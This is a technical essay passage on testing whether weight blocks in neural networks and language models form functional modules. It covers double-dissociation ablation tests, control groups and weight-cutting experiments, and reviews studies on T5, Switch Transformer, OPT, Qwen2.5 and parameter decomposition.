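
Removing A lowers the bracket score by 30 points and the French score by 4. Removing a random group lowers them by 7 and 5, so removing A harms French about as much as removing any similar group would. Removing B lowers the bracket score by 6 points and the French score by 28. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. A single number can summarise it: (30 − 4) − (6 − 28) = 48.

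The result for A alone would be weaker evidence, because closing brackets might be so fragile an ability that removing anything harms it. If removing B left 66% on brackets and 77% on French, removing either group would harm brackets more than French, and the summary would fall to (30 − 4) − (24 − 3) = 5.

Points on two different tests are not really comparable, so it helps to compare within each column too. Removing A harms performance on the bracket test more than removing B does, and removing B harms performance on the French test more than removing A does. Both comparisons would still hold if one test were scored on a different scale.

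Computing the same summary for many pairs of matched random groups shows how often chance produces a value as large as 48. Sixteen groups and 10 abilities give 5,400 such two-by-two tables, and some will have large values by chance. Choosing the groups and abilities on half of the texts and testing them on the other half avoids this problem.

### Controls for ablation

The random groups should come from the same layer as the block and have the same number of neurons, similar energy in their input and output weights, and similar activity. Activity matters because some neurons do nothing. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in some early layers of Meta's OPT-66B, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. A random group of 100 neurons from such a layer would contain fewer than 30 neurons that activate, on average, so a block of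 100 active neurons would look important by comparison even if it had no special role.

To match the groups, one can sort the layer's neurons into bins by weight energy and average squared activation, then replace each neuron in the block with a random one from its bin. A stricter control pools the neurons of groups A and B and divides them at random into two new groups of the original sizes. Both divisions use the same neurons, so if the dissociation disappears, it depended on how the block search divided them.

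The result of a removal test can also depend on how the neurons are removed. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to zero changes the next layer's input a lot, although the neuron carries almost no information about the text. Setting it to its average of 5 changes very little. Replacing the activation with its value on another text keeps it realistic but can introduce misleading information from that text. Adding noise requires an arbitrary choice of how much to add. A result that appears under only one of these methods may be an artifact of that method.

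Removing several groups at once can hide their importance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that two parts may cancel each other. If one group adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one changes it by 5. When two groups do the same job, removing either one may change little because the other still does it, while removing both can have a large effect. Removing groups both singly and in pairs therefore helps to detect both cases.

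Held-out tasks show whether the group supports an ability in general or only matters for the examples used to identify it. If Python examples were used to link the group to closing brackets, removing it should also make the model worse at closing brackets in LaTeX. The test should also include unrelated abilities and ordinary text, because a group whose removal harms everything is important but not specialised.

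### Cutting weights within and between blocks

Removing a group of neurons removes all their connections, both inside the block and outside it, so the result doesn't show whether the block's boundary matters. One can test the boundary by leaving the neurons in place and comparing two weight changes of equal energy, one inside the blocks and one between them.

In the small matrix from the first section, eight threes lie inside the two blocks and eight ones lie between them. Setting the ones to 0 changes eight entries by 1 each. Lowering the threes to 2 also changes eight entries by 1 each. Both changes have energy 8. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same mean square s², then for any change ΔW

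$$\mathbb E\,\|\Delta W\,x\|^2=s^2\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2 ,$$

so both edits disturb the outputs equally on average. If one edit does more damage to the model's behaviour, the reason must lie in the real inputs or in what later layers do with the outputs.

If the blocks function separately, cutting the connections between them should do little harm, and weakening A's block should mainly harm A's ability. If both edits do similar damage, the weak connections between the blocks matter as much per unit of energy as the strong ones within them.

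The test needs to measure the damage to each group separately, because the total can hide a difference between the edits. In the earlier example, inputs 2 and 3 usually have the value 10 and inputs 1 and 4 the value 1. Cutting the cross-block weights then changes outputs 1 and 3 by 20 each, and weakening the blocks changes them by 2 each. The figures are reversed for outputs 2 and 4, so the total disturbance is the same for both edits. A second version of the test can match the edits by $W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb E[x_j^2]$ to account for the size of the inputs.

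Lowering every weight in a block by a third mostly makes the block's output smaller, which may harm the model less than deleting connections. Another version of the test therefore pairs each cross-block weight with a within-block weight of about the same size in the same row, then deletes either all the paired cross-block weights or all the paired within-block weights. Very large within-block weights may have no match and so stay in place. Repeating the test with random group boundaries shows how much difference to expect by chance.

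The model doesn't store interface matrices, so testing their blocks takes an extra step. Let M be the product of a later up matrix and an earlier down matrix, with the normalisation gains folded in. Later neuron i receives $M_{ij}a_j/s$ directly from earlier neuron j, where $a_j$ is the earlier neuron's activation and s is the token's normalisation divisor. While the model runs, one can subtract only these terms from the later neurons' inputs for the chosen pairs of neurons.

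For the output-realized matrices in the published language-model heatmaps, one can edit the later weight matrix. If $M=W_{k+1}U_k^{(R)}$ and $M_{\text{cross}}$ contains only the cross-block entries, the edit is

$$W_{k+1}\;\to\;W_{k+1}-M_{\text{cross}}\,(U_k^{(R)})^\top .$$

The columns of $U_k^{(R)}$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the edit has the same energy as the entries it removes. It also affects signals from other layers along the same directions, so it makes sense only if the two matrices follow one another in the network.

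### Earlier studies

The functional tests from 2020 to 2023 are now mostly of historical interest because they used small networks or language models much weaker than today's. They also grouped different things, and a study tests weight blocks directly only if it derives its groups from the weights.

#### Weight groups in image networks

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested groups of neurons based on correlated activations and groups based on the weights, which they found with the same kind of spectral clustering as the 2021 study of clusterability. They divided most of their image classifiers into 16 groups and the largest ones into 32, then split each group by layer. They removed each resulting set of neurons, measured how much performance fell, and compared that drop with the drops from removing 19 random sets of the same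 size from the same layer.

They converted each set's rank among the 20 into a percentile p, with low values for the most important sets, and averaged −ln p over the sets in a network. The average expected by chance is 0.98. This statistic gives extra weight to very important sets. If half of the sets ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be about 1.86, even though the average rank would be the same as for random sets.

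The groups were important more often than expected by chance, but they were not always more important on average. Neurons in the same group tended to respond to the same image features, though not to the same classes. Both findings held even for groups based only on weights, so they are modest evidence that weight groups can reflect function. The random sets used for comparison matched the groups in size and layer, but not in weight energy or activity.

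#### Groups of neurons in T5 and Switch Transformer

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues examined the encoders of T5 and Switch Transformer, a similar model in which every second layer has a mixture of experts instead of an ordinary MLP. They used Switch Transformer's own experts as its groups of neurons and grouped T5's neurons with MoEfication. MoEfication can cluster neurons by either input weights or co-activations, and the paper's main text doesn't specify which was used, so the T5 results are not a clear test of weight blocks.

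The researchers scored the neurons on 576 yes-or-no questions of three types:

- 529 asked which of two meanings a word had in a sentence.
- 39 asked whether a fact was correct. The false versions had the wrong person, place or thing at one end of a relation.
- 8 came from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

For each text, they took the neuron's highest activation over all the tokens. They then computed the neuron's average precision, which is high when texts with the answer "yes" produce the strongest activations. They counted the 1% of neurons in each layer with the highest average precision as specialised for that question. They then tested whether each group contained more specialised neurons than a random distribution would give, at a significance level of 0.001. The table shows the share of groups that passed.

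| Model and grouping | Word meanings | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5, trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch, untrained, random groups | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch, trained, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch, trained, own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

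A quarter of T5's random groups passed the significance test for word meanings because the test treats the questions as independent, although the same neurons do well on many of them. The trained model with random groups is therefore the right baseline. The gain over this baseline is modest for word meanings and large for facts and language tasks.

Some of that gain may come from the grouping method. Neurons that have similar input weights or fire together get similar scores on any question, so grouping them will concentrate the high scorers in a few groups. Applying MoEfication to an untrained T5 would measure this effect, but the comparison includes only random groups for untrained models.

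Zhang and colleagues also disrupted the groups by adding noise to them. They divided each T5 layer into 96 groups, ranked these by their scores on four datasets, and disrupted the highest-ranked groups in the last four layers. Disrupting 10% of the groups in those layers, about 3% of all groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of random guessing. Once more than about 6% of the neurons were disrupted, disrupting whole groups lowered accuracy more than disrupting the same number of individually high-scoring neurons. This held for the four datasets and for five others.

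These results suggest that neurons in a group work together and that the groups matter beyond the datasets used to identify them. They don't show a double dissociation, because the experiment didn't compare groups for different abilities. The noise could have damaged language processing in general.

The evidence from Switch Transformer was weaker. The researchers restricted the last four layers to either specialised or unspecialised experts and then fine-tuned the model. It averaged 74.5 on seven tasks with the specialised experts, 72.8 with the unspecialised ones and 73.2 with no restriction. Fine-tuning may have restored some of the lost performance, so the small difference doesn't show how much the original model depended on its specialised experts.

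In a T5 model trained from scratch, the ranking of MoEfication groups on each question also became fairly stable after about 15% of training, compared with about 75% for individual neurons. The rankings of random groups stabilized later than those of MoEfication groups, so averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain the difference.

#### Weight masks

Csordás and colleagues started from functions instead of groups. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept or removed each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights the function didn't need. The masks defined their groups, and the kept weights could lie anywhere in a matrix.

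They distinguished specialisation, in which different functions use different weights, from reuse, in which the same function uses the same weights wherever the network needs it. To test reuse, they trained small networks to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. Guessing gives about 1% accuracy.

| Weights removed | Feed-forward: a + b | Feed-forward: c + d | Recurrent: a + b | Recurrent: c + d |
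|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is close to a perfect double dissociation, especially in the recurrent network. Yet both sets of weights perform addition, which the networks learned twice because the inputs and outputs were separate. Two blocks in a transformer could likewise pass every ablation test and still do the same kind of work on different inputs. Showing that they do different kinds of work requires testing what each block computes as well as which outputs depend on it.

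When the networks had to add or multiply numbers using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the first and last layers. Even there the separation was incomplete, and Csordás and colleagues thought it might not prevent interference.

They also tested small transformers on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" to be translated into actions. The transformers had learned all the combinations of words before masking. Masks trained on only some of these combinations removed weights that the others needed, even though the same rules applied to all of them. Some weights were therefore specific to particular combinations, not to a general rule.

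One can also test weight blocks by learning a mask for an ability and measuring how many of the kept weights fall inside each block. Shuffling the group labels gives the number to expect by chance. If the kept weights are no more concentrated in the blocks than that, the blocks don't match the ability.

#### Input-based and output-based groups

Lange and colleagues clustered units by their activations and gradients in small networks that classified handwritten digits, so their study is not a test of weight blocks. One measure was the covariance of two units' activations. Another was based on

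$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations and L is the loss. It is large when changing one unit alters the effect of the other on the loss. As the earlier discussion of grouping noted, measures based on inputs and measures based on outputs gave quite different groups. Channels that are active together may therefore affect different outputs, and a group that passes the co-activity test may still fail an ablation test.

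Dropout raised modularity Q more than any other form of regularisation the researchers tried, although they had expected it to weaken the groups by spreading functions over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near copies of one another. The researchers suggest this may also explain why dropout strengthened the weight groups in Filan and colleagues' networks. If so, clearer groups can reflect more redundancy rather than more division of labour.

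#### A forum study of OPT

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post, examined two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. It compared activations instead of clustering the weights, because a graph of an attention layer depends on the number of tokens and there is no obvious number to choose. The inputs were four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code.

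In some layers of the smaller model, the machine-learning papers had activations similar to one another, and so did the Linux kernel code. The news articles' activations had little in common. The post reported no strong evidence for or against modularity, but its method couldn't have settled the question. It compared texts by cosine similarity, which can be 0 even when two texts use the same channels, and it didn't group channels.

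The post also proposed a more demanding test. If researchers could keep only the parts of a model that write code, what remains should continue a passage of Shakespeare with code.

### Recent work on language models

Researchers have since shown that removing selected neurons can harm one ability more than others. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) uses a small dataset for a target skill, such as coding, to choose which neurons to remove, and removing them harms that skill most. *Modularity in Transformers* combines this kind of pruning with MoEfication groups in Mistral 7B and a vision transformer, and reports clusters of task-specific neurons that overlap to different degrees.

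Pruning neurons that were chosen because they matter for a task is much more likely to harm that task selectively, so it is a weaker test of modules than removing groups that were fixed in advance. A search for weight blocks should therefore fix the groups before testing them on tasks.

#### Modules from activations in Qwen2.5

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used activations to group the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The method assigned each neuron and each text to one module, so that a module's neurons were highly active on its texts. Modules could span several layers, and the method favoured modules of similar size.

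A heatmap of the average activations in the 7B model had bright diagonal blocks. By itself this is weak evidence, because the method chose the neurons and the texts to make those cells bright. A better test used each module's average activity to predict which of seven categories a new text belonged to, such as mathematics, translation or coding. With 20 modules in the 7B model, the accuracy was about 82%, compared with about 14% for guessing if the categories are balanced.

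However, groups from ordinary k-means reached 79% to 80%. The comparison didn't include random groups, so it is unclear how much the accuracy depends on grouping the neurons well. The modules respond to different kinds of text, but the study reports no ablation test that would show whether the model relies on them for different abilities.

#### Parts of the weights in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues worked with the weights more directly. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and wrote each of its 24 attention and MLP matrices approximately as a sum of simple parts:

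$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each part reads one input direction $v_c$ and writes one output direction $u_c$, like a singular mode, but the directions of different parts need not be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than rows or columns. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, with a value g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by a number between g and 1, so a part with a lower g can be weakened more, up to complete removal at g = 0.

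The goal of training is to find parts such that as few as possible are important for each token, and weakening the unimportant ones in any combination leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Some combinations are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to damage the predictions as much as possible. This search helps expose parts that only seem unimportant because their effects cancel out.

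About 10,000 parts remained in use, of which 205 were important for a typical token. Keeping only the parts with any importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the 205 parts capture much of its behaviour but leave out a good deal of what it learned late in training.

The adversarial test also found limits. This table shows how far the predictions moved from the original model's as the search for damaging combinations went on longer:

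| Search steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |

A long enough search can find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts that ruin the predictions when weakened. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but the result means that these parts are unimportant only when weakened in ordinary combinations. To check their understanding further, they edited parts by hand and changed how the model predicts emotions.

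The groups here are parts of weights, but they are identified by running the model on data. Using them tests whether weights divide into functional pieces, but not whether blocks found from the weights alone are such pieces. In the attention layers, the parts typically spanned several heads, so grouping the rows by head would have split many of them.

These parts could still test a block search on the same model. The share of a part's energy inside rows R and columns C is

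$$\frac{\sum_{i\in R}u_i^2}{\|u\|^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\in C}v_j^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

With eight equal blocks, a part that spreads evenly over all the channels has 1/64 of its energy in each block, or 1/8 in all eight. If most parts have much more than 1/64 of their energy in one block, and parts in the same block are important for related texts, the blocks reflect the model's computation. If the parts spread evenly, the blocks don't reflect how that computation is organised.

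### Features spread over many channels

A common objection to any grouping of channels is that a network may store each feature along a direction that combines many channels, in which case the grouping would split every feature across groups. Storing features this way lets the network represent more features than it has channels, with some interference between them.

Two features with strengths f and g can be stored in two channels as f + g and f − g. The next layer can recover f as half the sum of the channels and g as half their difference. Setting the first channel to 0 changes the recovered values to (f − g)/2 and (g − f)/2, so it damages both features equally. Subtracting the average of the two channels from each leaves g and −g, which removes f and keeps g intact. The features are separate, but showing this requires removing a combination of the channels instead of a single one.

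The problem grows with the number of channels. If a feature's direction is random among 4,096 channels, a group of 256 holds on average 6.25% of its squared length, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. All 16 groups would then hold nearly the same share of every feature, and removing any one group should harm all abilities by roughly similar amounts.

A double dissociation that survives the controls is therefore evidence against fully random spreading, at least for the abilities tested. The objection is stronger against negative results. If ablating any one group harms all the abilities equally, the functions may still be separate along directions that the grouping couldn't find.

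A second reply is that neurons in an MLP have fixed axes, and some specialise. *Neurons in Large Language Models* reports that many neurons in the early layers of the OPT models detect particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. The objection is therefore weaker for groups of MLP neurons than for groups of residual-stream channels.

One can also look for directions instead of channels, as Bushnaq and colleagues do and as Saha and colleagues did in recurrent networks. This answers the objection to using channels, but even if it works, it wouldn't show that the blocks in a heatmap have separate functions.

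A milder objection is that the groups exist but may not work separately. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) reports that language models benefit substantially from interactions across regions when they acquire skills. It recommends fine-tuning methods that use distributed learning instead of rigid changes to individual modules. Cutting the weights between blocks can test whether an ability depends on such interactions. If this harms the ability as much as cutting weights of equal total energy inside the blocks, the ability depends on interaction between the groups, even when most of the energy lies within them.
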